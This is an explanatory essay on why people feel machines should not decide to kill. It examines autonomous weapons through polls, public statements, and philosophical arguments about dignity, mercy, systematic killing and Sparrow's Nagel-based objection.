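# Why people feel that machines should not decide to kill

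## What is the intuition, and what would explain it?

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human input. Many people judge that such a machine should not decide to kill a person, and they do so before hearing any argument for that view. This intuition appears in papal speeches, UN reports and opinion polls, and it has helped to keep diplomats talking about a treaty for more than a decade. Philosophers and psychologists disagree about where it comes from.

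In a hypothetical case, a commander in an armed group is planning attacks. He is a liable target, meaning that the ethics and law of war allow the other side to attack him. In one version, a pilot at a console watches him through a drone's camera, recognises him and fires a missile that kills him and hurts no one else. In the other, an officer has activated software that searches the area, matches the man to a description and fires. The drone looks the same from the outside, the same missile kills him at the same minute, and the pilot would have fired too. Many people still feel that the second strike is wrong in a way that the first is not.

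*The Ethics & Morality of Robotic Warfare* (Horowitz, 2016) asks readers to imagine a drone much like the second one. It resembles the American Reaper, but once an operator has switched it on, it can fly around the world and attack particular people. Horowitz, a political scientist, thought at the time that no military was planning to build it. By November 2026, activists were saying that armed drones able to strike on their own had already been used in a few conflict zones, though not widely (ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026).

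A remote-controlled weapon, by contrast, is operated from a distance by a human who chooses each target, as with a piloted drone. The two kinds of weapon differ in whether a human or a machine chooses the target, not in distance, since everyone on the attacking side is far away in both versions of the strike.

The line between them is less sharp in practice. Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on unlawful killings, treated autonomy as a continuum. A human may be "in the loop", choosing targets, or "on the loop", watching the machine with the power to override it. But Heyns (2013), in *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions*, pointed out that the override is worth little when a machine chooses in nanoseconds, using information the supervisor cannot access. He counted such weapons as autonomous in effect. Even with full autonomy, people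 stay in what he called the "wider loop", because they set the machine's goals and decide to switch it on. Saying that a machine "decides" means that its program's processing determines whom the weapon attacks, and does not imply free will or consciousness. Horowitz saw a further difficulty with simple weapons. If a homing munition "selects" its target, autonomous weapons have existed since the Second World War.

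### Who voices it

Heyns gave an early and careful statement of the intuition. He asked whether it might still be "inherently wrong to let autonomous machines decide who and when to kill", even if the machines could obey the law of war and saved lives on average. He meant the question to cover enemy fighters as well as civilians. He thought that "machines lack morality and mortality" and so should not hold powers of life and death over humans. He also warned that states could not ignore the strength of people's intuitive reactions.

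Stop Killer Robots, the coalition that campaigns for a treaty, writes on its website of "digital dehumanisation and the automation of violence". The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, told diplomats in May 2025 that machines with the power to take lives without human control are "politically unacceptable, morally repugnant" and should be banned. In August 2026, he and Mirjana Spoljaric, president of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), issued a joint appeal that described the world as "dangerously close to crossing a moral red line".

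Two popes have said that machines should not decide to kill. Pope Francis (2024) told G7 leaders that "no machine should ever choose to take the life of a human being." His successor, Leo XIV, wrote in an encyclical of May 2026 that people must not hand the choice to kill over to "opaque or automated processes". *Vatican urges strict regulation of artificial intelligence in war* (Human Rights Watch, 2026) quotes both statements. *Pope Leo says AI ‘must be disarmed’ ahead of weapons talks* (Silverman, 2026) reports that in October Leo urged the states about to meet in Geneva to move toward a ban. The meeting ended on 21 November 2026 with an agreement to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but no commitment to binding rules, ABC News reported.

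### What the polls measure

The public seems to lean the same way. In late 2018 the polling company Ipsos surveyed 18,795 adults in 26 countries for Human Rights Watch and the campaign. As Ipsos reported in *Six in Ten (61%) Respondents Across 26 Countries Oppose the Use of…* (2019), 61% opposed the use of these weapons in war, 22% supported it and 17% were unsure. Opponents were a majority in 22 countries, with Turkey the highest at 78%. India was the only country where more people supported the weapons (50%) than opposed them (37%), and its sample over-represented people who were better off and online. A similar Ipsos study in January 2017 had found 56% opposed overall.

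Ipsos then gave the opponents a list of concerns and let them choose as many as they liked. Two thirds (66%) chose the statement that the weapons would "cross a moral line because machines should not be allowed to kill", and 54% chose the concern that they would be unaccountable. (One table in the release gives 48%, but the country figures average about 54%.) Fewer chose technical failures (45%), illegality (21%) or cost (10%). The answers varied considerably by country. Among American opponents, 70% chose the moral objection and only 19% chose technical failures, while in Peru more chose technical failures (72%) than the moral objection (62%).

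These answers are weaker evidence about the source of the intuition than they look. The most popular option, "machines should not be allowed to kill", nearly restates the intuition without saying what produces it. The percentages also add up to about 209, so the average opponent ticked about two reasons, and nobody asked which would have been enough alone. Someone who chose both the moral line and technical failures might or might not drop the objection once the failures stopped.

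The bigger problem is that the poll named no alternative. Respondents were told that the weapons would select and attack targets without human intervention, and that humans choose the targets of current drones, then asked how they felt about using the new weapons in war. A pacifist would answer "oppose", as would someone who dislikes all killing from the air, including by piloted drones, and someone who would accept the strike on the commander if a pilot fired the missile. Only the third person objects to the machine's deciding, but the 61% includes all three. To distinguish them, a researcher has to compare the pilot's strike with the program's while keeping everything else the same, including deaths, risks and success. Researchers have run several of these outcome-matched experiments, on people's choices between strikes and on their moral judgments of them.

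### Two kinds of objection

Many objections to autonomous weapons concern things the machines may do badly. A robot may fail to notice that a soldier is wounded or trying to surrender, or it may mistake a civilian carrying a large piece of metal for a fighter. An enemy may hack it. These objections are contingent, because better technology could remove them. They can also become arguments for using the machines. Heyns observed that a frightened soldier who cannot tell whether a stranger is a combatant may shoot at once, whereas a robot can go closer and return fire only when fired upon. It also does not kill out of revenge or panic. Heyns even raised the possibility that, if machines came to obey the law of war better than soldiers do, armies might have a duty to use them.

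A non-contingent objection would stand even if the machine performed perfectly. Heyns called his question "an overriding consideration" because, if it is wrong in principle for a machine to make the decision to kill, no level of technical competence can make up for it. The strike on the commander isolates objections of this kind because the machine found the right man and killed nobody else, and a human in its place would have done the same.

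The accountability objection is harder to classify. Horowitz imagined a robot soldier that is sent to clear a building of insurgents but kills noncombatants instead. The programmer never foresaw the situation, and the commander could not reasonably have predicted what the robot would do. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap, a harm for which no one can fairly be held responsible, because no human controlled or foresaw it and the machine cannot answer for it. Better sensors would make such cases rarer but would not settle who is responsible for the rest. A rule might settle that, and Heyns suggested that states could assign responsibility before they deploy the weapon. Horowitz considered holding the commander responsible for the robot as for a human unit, though he doubted that this would be fair to a commander who had done nothing wrong. If a machine never erred, there would be no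 misdeed to answer for, so on one reading the objection is contingent. Heyns would not have accepted that reading, because he thought that a human being has to take responsibility for every life lost in war, and he made no exception for lawful killings.

Most of the public statements mix contingent objections with objections in principle. Leo uses the word "opaque" for a fault that engineers might fix, and "automated" for one they could fix only by giving up the weapon's autonomy. Guterres and Spoljaric's appeal combines a moral red line with concerns about harm to civilians and the difficulty of establishing who is responsible for errors. Francis's sentence comes closest to the bare intuition because he attached no condition to it. A person can sincerely agree with all of these statements and still have only contingent worries, which is partly why public support for a ban does not show that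 people object in principle.

### Explaining it and justifying it

Why people have the intuition is a separate question from whether it is correct. If psychologists found that people recoil from autonomous weapons for the same reason they recoil from a doll that looks a little too alive, that would explain the judgment, but the judgment could still be true on other grounds. Likewise, a philosopher might produce a sound argument that death by machine decision wrongs the victim, even if none of the people who told Ipsos they were opposed had such an argument in mind. Philosophers connect the two questions when they make a debunking argument, which is an argument that a belief is unjustified because what causes people to hold it has nothing to do with whether it is true. Such an argument requires a well-supported account of the cause.

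Most of the candidate explanations can therefore be read as claims about either psychology or ethics. In the dignity explanation, for example, Heyns wrote that "death by algorithm" treats people like "pests or objects". The ethical claim is that it does treat people this way, and the psychological claim is that people object because it seems to them that it does. Ariadna Pop, a philosopher and Swiss diplomat, discussed his phrase on the ICRC's blog in 2018 and doubted the ethical claim, arguing that every weapon destroys a person's capacity to choose. Even if she is right, the psychological claim could still be true.

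Other writers think the problem lies with the attacker. Some argue that nobody decides to kill the victim, because the officer who switched the machine on did not choose him and the program cannot decide in the sense that matters. Others accept that the program decides, but object that it cannot do so for moral reasons, as a conscientious soldier can. A third explanation is that people want someone to blame. A fourth is dread. Risk psychologists use the term "dread risk" for a hazard that people feel is uncontrollable, catastrophic and imposed on them, and that they fear more than its expected toll would suggest. A machine that seems unpredictable or uncanny may set off a similar fear. The simplest explanation is that people expect machines to make more mistakes than humans.

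These explanations predict different judgments when the details of the strike change. If people object only because they fear mistakes, they should stop objecting once they believe the machine is as accurate as the pilot. This is hard to test, because respondents who are told that the two are equally accurate may privately doubt it. The best test of whether people want someone to blame is to name an officer who answers for the strike. Doing so should matter little to people who are concerned about dignity. It should also matter little to those who object that no person decided to kill the man, because an officer who accepts responsibility still hasn't chosen him, unless the army changes the procedure so that the officer does.

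Landmines are a useful test case because a mine kills without any human choosing the victim, yet has nothing resembling a mind. If people object because nobody decided to kill this particular person, they should find a mine as bad as a drone that picks its own targets. If they object to a decision made without moral reasons, they might not object to a mine, since it makes no decision. The explanations are partly compatible, and several may apply to the same person. Taken separately, they predict the following.

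| Explanation | Machine does as well as the pilot | Machine errs less | An officer answers for the strike | A landmine instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected mistakes | No objection | People prefer the machine | No change | Strong objection: a mine cannot tell a soldier from a child |
| Affront to dignity | Objection stays | Stays, though lives saved may outweigh it | Stays | At least as strong: a mine responds to a weight |
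| No one decided to kill him | Stays | Stays | Stays, unless the officer chose the man | As strong |
| No moral reasons behind the decision | Stays | Stays | Stays, unless the officer chose the man | Weaker: a mine decides nothing |
| No one to blame | Weak if the strike goes right, strong if it goes wrong | Weaker: fewer wrongs to answer for | Mostly gone | Depends on whether anyone answers for laying it |
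| Dread | Stays | Falls only a little | Falls only a little | Weak if the dread is of uncanny minds, strong if it is of losing control |

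## Does death by machine decision violate human dignity?

Most writers who think it wrong in principle for a machine to decide to kill say that the decision violates human dignity. Heyns, Human Rights Watch and several philosophers have made this argument. It covers at least four complaints, and a person could accept any one of them and reject the others: that the weapon treats its target as an object, that a machine cannot understand the value of a life, that the target has nobody to ask for mercy, and that systematic killing degrades both victims and killers.

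"Dignity" here means the worth that every human being has simply as a human being, a definition that Zając (2020), in *No Right To Mercy*, takes from the philosopher Dieter Birnbacher. Sharkey (2019), in *Autonomous weapons systems, killer robots and human dignity*, uses the concentration camps to illustrate a puzzle with this meaning. People say that the guards robbed prisoners of their dignity, but also that every prisoner had a dignity no one could take away. The usual solution is to distinguish a person's worth, which is permanent, from their standing and self-respect, which others can damage. On this view, someone violates a person's worth by treating that person as if they had none.

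The moral sense of "dignity", an unearned worth that all humans share, is fairly recent. Baker (2018), in *The Awkwardness of the Dignity Objection to Autonomous Weapons*, draws on Remy Debes, who edited a history of the concept. Magna Carta and the American Declaration of Independence do not mention human dignity, abolitionists and suffragists hardly ever used the word in its moral sense, and the English word did not have that sense until at least 1850. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights made this meaning common in 1948. Baker infers that the concept is a shaky basis for an argument. But Frederick Douglass condemned slavery without it, and people could object to a machine's decision to kill without calling it a violation of dignity.

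Two other killings help test the arguments. In one, a bomber crew at high altitude releases a bomb on coordinates where enemy soldiers have made camp. The crew chooses to kill but never sees the people it kills. In the other, a soldier who hates his enemies and enjoys killing them lawfully shoots a liable target at close range. Both killings may be troubling, but humans make the decision in both. A dignity argument that applies just as strongly to these killings may still be sound, but it does not explain why it seems wrong for a machine to decide.

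### Treating the target as an object

The best-known argument comes from Immanuel Kant's principle that nobody should treat a person merely as a thing:

1. To treat a person as a mere object violates his dignity.
2. An attack by an autonomous weapon treats its target as a mere object.
3. So an attack by an autonomous weapon violates its target's dignity.

Aaron Johnson and Sidney Axinn wrote in 2013 that programming a robot to kill a human treats a rational being "as if it were merely an object", a passage Pop quoted on the ICRC's blog. Rosert and Sauer (2019), in *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons*, give the modern form of the argument, in which the victim becomes "a data point in an automated killing machinery". Renic and Schwarz (2023), in *Crimes of Dispassion*, describe how recognition software turns a person into data. The software takes in an image as an array of numbers for the colour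 and brightness of each pixel, looks for features that its training has tied to a label such as "enemy", and returns the label with a percentage of confidence.

Kant's principle is mostly about using people. Haiden (2025), in *Non-conscious on conscious violence*, mentions a German case that fits it well. The Federal Constitutional Court ruled that the armed forces could not shoot down an airliner hijacked by terrorists, because the state would be using the passengers as a means to protect people on the ground. The commander targeted in the drone strike is not being used in this way, because his enemies would be just as well off if he had stayed at home. Zając argues that soldiers fire at an enemy because he is a threat, and that while he remains one, they cannot act on any other value he has. Once he surrenders or falls wounded, the law of war requires them to act on it.

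Perhaps the objection is that killing people by machine shows contempt for them. Kahn (2022), in *Lethal autonomous weapon systems and respect for human dignity*, imagines a university sending a robot into a derelict building to find and kill disease-carrying vermin. Hardly anyone would mind. Sending a similar robot against people seems to express the view that they are vermin too. Zając replies that nobody offers vermin the chance to surrender or treats their wounds, whereas a weapon that complied with the law of war would have to respect both surrender and injury.

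The bomb is a serious problem for this argument. Its crew have only a pair of coordinates, which is less information about the people below than the drone's program has about the commander. Koch (2024), in *Human Dignity and “Autonomous” Robotics*, warns campaigners that other military systems also reduce people to data points, and that states that have used them successfully are unlikely to agree that they were violating anyone's dignity. The cruel soldier is a problem for the opposite reason. He enjoys his cruelty because he knows his victim is a person. If the wrong were treating people as objects, his act would be less wrong than the bomber crew's. Yet humiliation, which depends on the victim being a person, is about the clearest violation of dignity. Koch's example is the guards at Abu Ghraib, who photographed naked prisoners.

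### Grasping what a life is worth

A different argument concerns what goes on in the killer, or fails to:

1. No one may take a life without understanding what a life is worth.
2. A machine has no such understanding.
3. So no one may leave the decision to take a life to a machine.

Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch stated the first premise strongly in a 2018 report that Zając quotes. She wrote that whoever takes a life must first "truly understand the value of a human life and the significance of its loss." The philosopher Peter Asaro concluded that deaths without an intentional and meaningful decision behind them are "meaningless and arbitrary". Rosert and Sauer cite him when they argue that such killing denies victims recognition as humans in death.

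Zając argues that if a machine reliably picks the targets that experts in the law of war would pick, its choices are no more arbitrary than theirs, because it is responding to the facts that matter. This answers the charge that the machine chooses at random, but not Asaro's objection that a death is arbitrary when nobody intended it.

Zając's objection to the first premise is stronger. Very few of the soldiers who have fought well in just wars can have had Docherty's thoughts in mind when they fired, and nobody could check which ones did. Zając argues that an enemy has a right to be treated in certain ways, but no right to be thought of in a certain way by his attackers. The people who need to appreciate the value of life are those who write the rules.

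Taken literally, the premise would forbid much of ordinary war. A cruel soldier fails the test, and a bomber crew may never think about the people below them. Heyns anticipated this objection. He granted that some humans lack any sense of what a life is worth, but thought that machines "by their very nature" must lack it. Renic and Schwarz similarly argue that humans constantly fall short of the standard, while machines lack the capacity to meet it. This distinguishes the machine from both the soldier and the crew, but it is hard to see how a capacity the killer never uses makes a difference to the person he kills.

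### Machines that are not conscious

Koch, a Catholic moral theologian, tries to set a standard low enough for ordinary soldiers to meet, which is that whoever kills must be aware of killing a human being. He argues that giving a machine power over one's body is not degrading, since most people would let a robot surgeon take out their appendix if it had a better record than human surgeons. Killing differs because it is final and does not serve the person who dies. A machine without consciousness is not aware of anything, so for it, he says, killing a person is no different from moving a pile of stones or potatoes.

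Like the intuition, this standard separates machines from human killers, since the bomber crew and the cruel soldier both know that they are killing human beings. However, Koch concedes that the argument "probably stands on shaky ground" because it rests on another intuition. He advises campaigners for a ban to rely on other arguments, especially about security.

Haiden, whose essay was shortlisted for the 2025 Berggruen Prize, develops the idea. Critics often complain that autonomous weapons are mindless. He asks them to imagine a very sophisticated one whose highest goal is to preserve human life, even if it must destroy itself to do so. It deliberates at length, kills rarely, and gives more weight to human life than an exhausted soldier would. If Heyns would still object to this weapon, as Haiden suspects, his objection must be that the machine is not conscious, meaning there is nothing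 it is like to be it, rather than that it does not think. Haiden calls killing by such a machine "non-conscious on conscious violence".

The philosopher Uriah Kriegel links consciousness to dignity. A customer who feels contempt for a waiter should realise on reflection that the waiter is not a background character in the customer's life, because he has his own point of view. Respect for persons begins with that recognition. A machine that isn't conscious could take great care of people without recognising them in this way.

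Haiden thinks he still has to explain why a dignified death requires a killer who can appreciate life, and he finds the usual explanations inadequate. One is that people who can kill at the push of a button will come to see their enemies as vermin. Haiden considers this speculation and argues that people could guard against it. Another is that those who use the weapons lose the chance to act as moral agents. He replies that someone still decides to launch the weapons, and that generals far from the front have always been able to act morally.

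Haiden gives more credit to the idea that using an autonomous weapon expresses disrespect. He compares it to a newspaper sending a critic with no feeling for music to review a piano recital. Even if the critic does her honest best, the newspaper has slighted the pianist. But the pianist might see it differently, for instance if the critic is widely read and her review helps his career. What an act expresses depends partly on the story people tell about it. Haiden concludes that until people settle which acts express the respect that conscious beings deserve, the argument does not show that such killing *necessarily* violates dignity.

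The consciousness version has another gap. The officer who activated the drone's software is conscious, and he knew that a human being would die. He was about as aware of this as the bomber crew, who also couldn't have said whom they were killing. Anyone who condemns his strike but excuses theirs has to hold that the machine did the killing in his case and that the crew did it in theirs. The objection also wouldn't apply to a conscious weapon, and Haiden says only that machines are not conscious "at least for now".

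### Having nobody to ask for mercy

Zając suspects that most intuitions about dignity in this debate are really about mercy. The argument runs as follows:

1. A person facing death is owed at least the possibility that his killer will relent out of compassion.
2. A machine has no compassion.
3. So a person whom a machine kills does not get what he is owed.

Heyns wrote that the target of an autonomous weapon has "no avenue, futile or not, of appealing to the humanity of the enemy". Mercy here means sparing someone the law allows one to kill, so it does not include accepting a surrender, which the law already requires. Haiden points out that engineers could build a machine to stop shooting as soon as people threw down their arms, and that surrendering to it might be safer than surrendering to soldiers, who sometimes torture or kill their prisoners.

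Combatants may have no right to mercy in this narrow sense. In *(Un)Dignified Killer Robots*, Saxton (2016) relies on Michael Walzer, whose work revived just war theory. Walzer collected stories of soldiers who held their fire out of fellow feeling. Saxton reads these acts as going beyond what morality requires, because soldiers need not risk their lives for their enemies. That reason is weaker for drones, piloted or not, because no one on the attacking side is in range.

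Zając argues that when a soldier spares an enemy, the risk often falls on someone else. During the Confederate evacuation of Richmond, Ulysses Grant saw enemy troops escaping over a bridge and chose not to bring up his artillery. He said that he "had not the heart" to fire on fleeing men and that he hoped to capture them soon. Over the following week those troops met his own men in some of the most desperate fighting of the war. Grant knew the wider situation and had the authority to put his soldiers at risk. A private lacks both that knowledge and that authority, so Zając expects acts of mercy by ordinary soldiers on the just side to do more harm than good on average. If their side is unjust, he says, they should not be fighting at all. But unjust armies will have autonomous weapons too, and the people they attack will lose whatever protection the attacking soldiers' reluctance to kill used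 to give them.

Zając takes more seriously the cases of children and people forced to fight. Paul Scharre, who writes on military technology, has described how his small unit was watching a village full of Taliban activity when the enemy used a six-year-old child as a spotter. Sparing the child meant failing the mission and perhaps facing an overwhelming attack, but the soldiers refused even to consider killing the child. An autonomous weapon with no special instructions would treat such a child like any other combatant, and would do the same to men who fight because someone has threatened to kill their families. Zając answers that commanders could set stricter rules where they expect to meet such people, and that a side with no soldiers at risk can choose to capture instead of kill. He adds that nobody would bother sending conscripts or children against such weapons, just as the machine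 gun put an end to cavalry charges. The comparison is not reassuring, since armies kept sending infantry against machine guns for years.

The mercy argument works no better than the others on the two test cases. If the chance to plead for mercy matters even when it is futile, the cruel soldier's victim has something that soldiers bombed in their sleep lack. That is an odd way to measure dignity, because begging a man who enjoys it would humiliate the victim further. The commander in the drone strike never knew that anyone was watching him, and the pilot would have fired anyway. When the program takes over, the commander loses only the possibility that a human might have changed his mind.

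### Killing by system

Renic and Schwarz look past the single strike to the organisation behind it:

1. Killing that runs on classification and procedure makes its victims seem less than human and deprives the killers of moral agency, and so weakens restraint.
2. Autonomous weapons always kill in this way.
3. So autonomous weapons degrade both the people they target and the people who use them.

The evidence for the first premise is historical. In the Second Boer War, the British swept the country in drives like a sporting shoot and measured success by a weekly "bag" of killed, captured and wounded. In Vietnam, American commanders counted bodies, and almost anyone in a conical hat or loose black clothing could be counted. An American intelligence source said that analysts in the drone programme stopped using a target's name and thought of him as a "selector". Renic and Schwarz see a milder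 form of the process that was at work in the mass murders of the last century in autonomous weapons, but they do not claim that the two are morally close.

Renic and Schwarz draw on the psychologist Herbert Kelman, who in 1973 named three things that weaken people's inhibitions against violence: authorisation, routine and dehumanisation. With autonomous weapons, they argue, the authority comes from the machine, because operators who do not understand its calculations tend to defer to them. Routine comes from dividing the work among designers, programmers and operators, each of whom attends to a small task. Sorting people into the software's categories dehumanises them. Critics point out that many of the worst killings in history were carried out calmly, in reply to defenders of the weapons who say that a machine never kills in a rage.

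The cruel soldier is therefore not a counterexample, because his violence is the hot kind, which Renic and Schwarz contrast with the cold kind. The bomb is harder to reconcile with their argument. A crew working through a list of coordinates is also part of a system, and so were the human pilots in the American drone programme. Renic and Schwarz accept this and say that the problem is older than autonomous weapons, which make it worse. That is a reasonable view about war, but it makes the difference between the pilot's strike and the computer program's strike one of degree.

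The Boer War and Vietnam are also weak examples because their horror came largely from the deaths of civilians, which makes it hard to tell how much came from the method of killing. Renic and Schwarz themselves write that discomfort with systematic killing comes "primarily from its historical association with inhumane and unjust harm", though they add that the process itself repels many people. If the discomfort comes mostly from that association, the intuition about the commander may be a reaction to other killings that resemble his.

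### Looking for what only these weapons share

Kahn argues that anyone who wants to ban autonomous weapons for the sake of dignity needs to find a property that every use of these weapons has, that nothing else has, and that is always inconsistent with human dignity. Opponents of the weapons have not agreed on one.

The most obvious ways in which autonomous weapons might violate dignity are also common to other weapons. Saxton asks whether the infantrymen mowed down by machine guns in the mud of the First World War died with more dignity than the victims of an autonomous machine gun would. Birnbacher, whose argument Sharkey sets out in detail, ties dignity to a short list of basic rights, including the right not to suffer severe humiliation and the right to a minimum quality of life. He grants that living under autonomous weapons could cause civilians enough mental pain to violate such rights,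 but so could living under missiles or piloted drones. He excludes combatants because soldiers are "part of the game". Zając shares many of Birnbacher's conclusions but thinks he is wrong to exclude combatants, because even a target who is liable to be killed can be wronged, for example if his enemies kill him by treachery or cause him needless pain.

The fact that something other than a human selects the target does set autonomous weapons apart, almost by definition. On the ICRC's blog, Pop considered whether this might violate dignity in an older sense, as a high rank that all humans now share. Being killed by a lesser being would then be an insult. She objected that animals, bacteria and viruses would insult their victims too. A defender could reply that somebody sends the weapon, which is not usually true of a virus. But then the insult comes from the sender, and the defender still has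 to explain why sending a machine is more insulting than sending a bomb.

So autonomous weapons share their plainly bad features with other weapons, and no one has shown that their distinctive feature is bad. This may not matter much to a campaigner, since a weapon can deserve a ban for faults it shares with others. It matters more for explaining the intuition, because people who have it distinguish between a pilot's strike and a program's.

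Kahn also argues that dignity can count in favour of using the machines. In his example, an officer fighting a just war must take a position, but the only soldiers available will probably attack civilians. If a very accurate autonomous weapon could do the job, respect for the civilians' dignity permits him to use it. If taking the position would also prevent mass atrocities, respect for dignity requires him to use the weapon. Kahn thinks this requirement holds even when well-behaved soldiers are available, provided the weapon is better than they are at telling soldiers from civilians. If killing enemy soldiers with the weapon does express contempt for them, it violates what he calls non-basic dignity, but exposing civilians to avoidable attack violates basic dignity. He holds, "rather dogmatically" as he admits, that basic dignity nearly always comes first.

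In all of these cases the machine is better at telling civilians from combatants than the people it replaces. When the pilot and the program do equally well, using the machine saves no extra civilians, so Kahn's priority rule gives no reason to prefer it. He accepts that if the weapons do express contempt, using them will often be wrong. His argument therefore counts against a total ban but is compatible with the intuition about the commander. Perišić (2025) also finds that, in the wider debate, writers who oppose a complete ban do not necessarily believe that the weapons respect human dignity.

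### Should opponents put dignity first?

Rosert and Sauer know most of these criticisms and still want the campaign to lead with dignity. They argue that the usual objection, that autonomous weapons cannot tell soldiers from civilians, could stop being true as the technology improves, and that it implies using the weapons against soldiers is fine. To the complaint that dignity is vague, they answer that the law of war already depends on vague ideas such as proportionality and unnecessary suffering. That is fair, but lawyers can agree on many clear cases of unnecessary suffering. The clear cases of violated dignity, such as torture and humiliation, do not resemble the strike on the commander.

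They also answer the objection that "when you are dead, you are dead" by arguing that the manner of death matters to the victim, and even more to the society that does the killing. If no soldier has to carry the burden of having killed, a democracy may lose touch with its humanitarian norms. The point about society is plausible, but it concerns the long-term effects on the attackers and would be true even if the dead had suffered no special wrong.

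Finally, they expect talk of dignity to catch on because the public's reaction is "mostly visceral" anyway. But only experiments can settle whether people have dignity in mind when they object.

Sharkey supports a ban but is warier of the dignity argument. She agrees that autonomous weapons violate dignity and that the word makes a good rallying cry. To show its drawbacks, she cites KAIST, a South Korean university that faced a boycott by researchers over its weapons work. Its president promised that it would do no research "counter to human dignity including autonomous weapons lacking meaningful human control". He clearly counted autonomous weapons as a violation, but nobody could tell what else he had ruled out. She also notes that other weapons violate dignity, and that ideas of what dignity is differ among philosophers, cultures and periods. She thinks the most convincing case against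 autonomous weapons is that machines cannot reliably distinguish civilians from combatants and have no real understanding of human situations. That objection depends largely on the limits of the technology, although she doubts that engineers will ever overcome them.

Baker worries that armed forces will probably prefer drones that can switch between a remote pilot and autonomous operation, so when one kills somebody, outsiders won't be able to tell whether it violated his dignity. He concedes that a hidden violation is still a violation, as when a peeping Tom is never caught. But he doubts that states will regulate something as crude as war on this basis, when its existing rules almost all aim to reduce physical harm. A peeping Tom also wrongs someone by looking at them, whereas if the commander suffered a wrong that he would not have suffered from the pilot, it depended entirely on whether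 an officer had set the drone to operate autonomously.

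## Is it a wrong to be killed when no one decided to kill you?

If the program wronged the commander in a way the pilot would not have, it may be because no person decided he should die. A speaker in the *Spotlight Session on Autonomous Weapons Systems at ICRC 34th International Conference* (2024) called this source of horror "The Missing Human", and listed it separately from the horror of machines with their own ideas about whom to harm and from the worry that machines know too little to be accurate.

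Some philosophers think that a strike no human decided on wrongs the victim, even when it is lawful and hits the right person. The best-known version of this argument comes from Robert Sparrow, a philosopher at Monash University in Australia, who based it on a Vietnam War-era essay.

### Hostility as a relation between people

In *War and Massacre*, Thomas Nagel (1972) inferred from public apathy about American atrocities in Vietnam that moral limits on war had little support. He wanted to show that some of those limits are more than conventions and hold even when breaking them would be useful.

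His principle is that anyone who treats a person with hostility must be able to justify it by something about that person. He thought of hostility as a relation between two people that continues even when one is trying to kill the other. Whatever someone intentionally does to an enemy must be "aimed at him as a subject" and should express an attitude to him, not merely to the situation he is part of.

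Nagel gives the example of a passenger quarrelling with a taxi driver over the fare. The passenger may argue as hotly as he likes, but it would be out of place to mock the driver's accent or flatten one of his tyres. In war, an enemy soldier is a proper object of attack because of the threat he poses, so soldiers may not attack civilians, who pose none. They may use weapons that stop an enemy, but not weapons designed to maim or disfigure him, because his face, like the driver's accent, is irrelevant to the conflict.

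Nagel also considered what an attacker could say to the victim. A soldier with a bayonet could say, "It's either you or me." Nobody could seriously tell the people of Hiroshima that they had to burn to give their government an incentive to surrender, because that reason has nothing to do with them. The pilot in the drone strike passes this test easily, because he could tell the commander, "You are planning attacks on us."

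### Sparrow's argument

In *Robots and respect*, Sparrow (2016) concedes that machines might identify military targets reliably, perhaps more reliably than humans, where there are few civilians, such as under the sea or in air combat. He wants to explain why it would still seem wrong to let them choose targets.

Sparrow reasons that Nagel's principle must leave room for killing, because otherwise it would forbid war. So a soldier can kill an enemy and still respect him, provided that he relates to him as a person. To do that, the soldier has to acknowledge whatever makes this person liable to attack, and allow that the person might turn out to be a civilian with a right not to be attacked. Sparrow thinks a soldier acknowledges the other's humanity by taking that possibility seriously, which only an agent can do. When an autonomous weapon launches an attack, no agent does this. Sparrow writes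 that "in some fundamental sense there is no one who decides" whether the target lives or dies, and he thinks this absence of human intention appears profoundly disrespectful.

The objection that no one decided to kill the victim does not depend on how well the weapon performs, although it would no longer apply if machines became moral agents. It also differs from the complaint that machines treat people as objects. If the weapon is not an agent, it cannot treat the victim as an object or as anything else, and the objection is that no one else considered the victim at all.

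In a 2016 interview with the journal Ethics & International Affairs, Sparrow said that the weapon is in some sense "determining who should live or die". This is compatible with his claim that no one decides, just as a thermostat can determine when the heating comes on without anyone deciding each time that the room is too cold.

Anthony Pfaff, a retired US Army colonel who researches military ethics at the Army War College, tries to explain what the target loses. In *Respect for Persons and the Ethics of Autonomous Weapons* (2019), he imagines a machine judge that can weigh more evidence than any human could. It cannot put itself in the defendant's place and ask whether it would have done the same, so it cannot discover a reason for leniency that nobody thought of in advance. Pfaff thinks this "impersonal and pre-determined process" seems wrong even if the verdict is correct, and that leaving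 decisions about civilians' lives to a machine seems wrong for similar reasons.

The comparison works less well for the commander. A court judges what a defendant deserves, and almost anything about his circumstances may be relevant. A soldier who fires at an enemy makes no such judgment. Whether someone is a liable target usually depends on far fewer facts, and in the hypothetical case the program got them right.

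Pfaff does not want a ban. He borrows the philosopher Arthur Applbaum's idea that if a rule sometimes helps a person and never harms him, people who follow the rule act for his sake. Pfaff concludes that an army could show respect for people by using weapons that are more precise than soldiers and never kill from rage or fatigue, even if the machine breaks the relation that Sparrow describes. This argument is reasonable when applied to civilians but weak when applied to the commander, because a weapon that is better at finding liable targets makes his death more likely.

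### Is the robot the killer or the weapon?

Sparrow noticed that his argument works only if the robot does the killing. One could equally regard the robot as a tool that an officer uses to try to kill people whose identity she does not yet know. There is then a relation between persons, namely the officer and the people she intends to kill.

Her ignorance does not seem to rule this out. An officer who fires a cruise missile at coordinates a thousand kilometres away probably does not know who is there. Someone who lays a mine knows even less, because who will step on it is not yet determined. Sparrow admits that if these people can stand in the right relation to their victims, it is not clear why an officer who launches an autonomous weapon could not. He adds that the comparison does not make any of these weapons look good, since many people are uneasy about mines and about killing strangers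 from far away.

This leaves him with a dilemma. If the robot does the killing, the relation between persons is missing, but it is hard to see how a machine that is not a moral agent could be the killer. If the robot is only a tool, the officer is the killer, and the objection gives much less reason to oppose autonomous weapons in particular.

Treating the robot as the killer creates another problem. Nagel's principle is about what people do to one another *intentionally*, so if no one intentionally killed the commander, no one broke the principle in killing him. A man struck by lightning has no relation with a killer either, and nobody has shown him disrespect. To show that the commander was wronged, we have to identify something a person did on purpose, and the obvious candidate is the officer's decision to launch. But if the wrong depends on her decision, the question is again whether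 she can respect the people her weapon kills.

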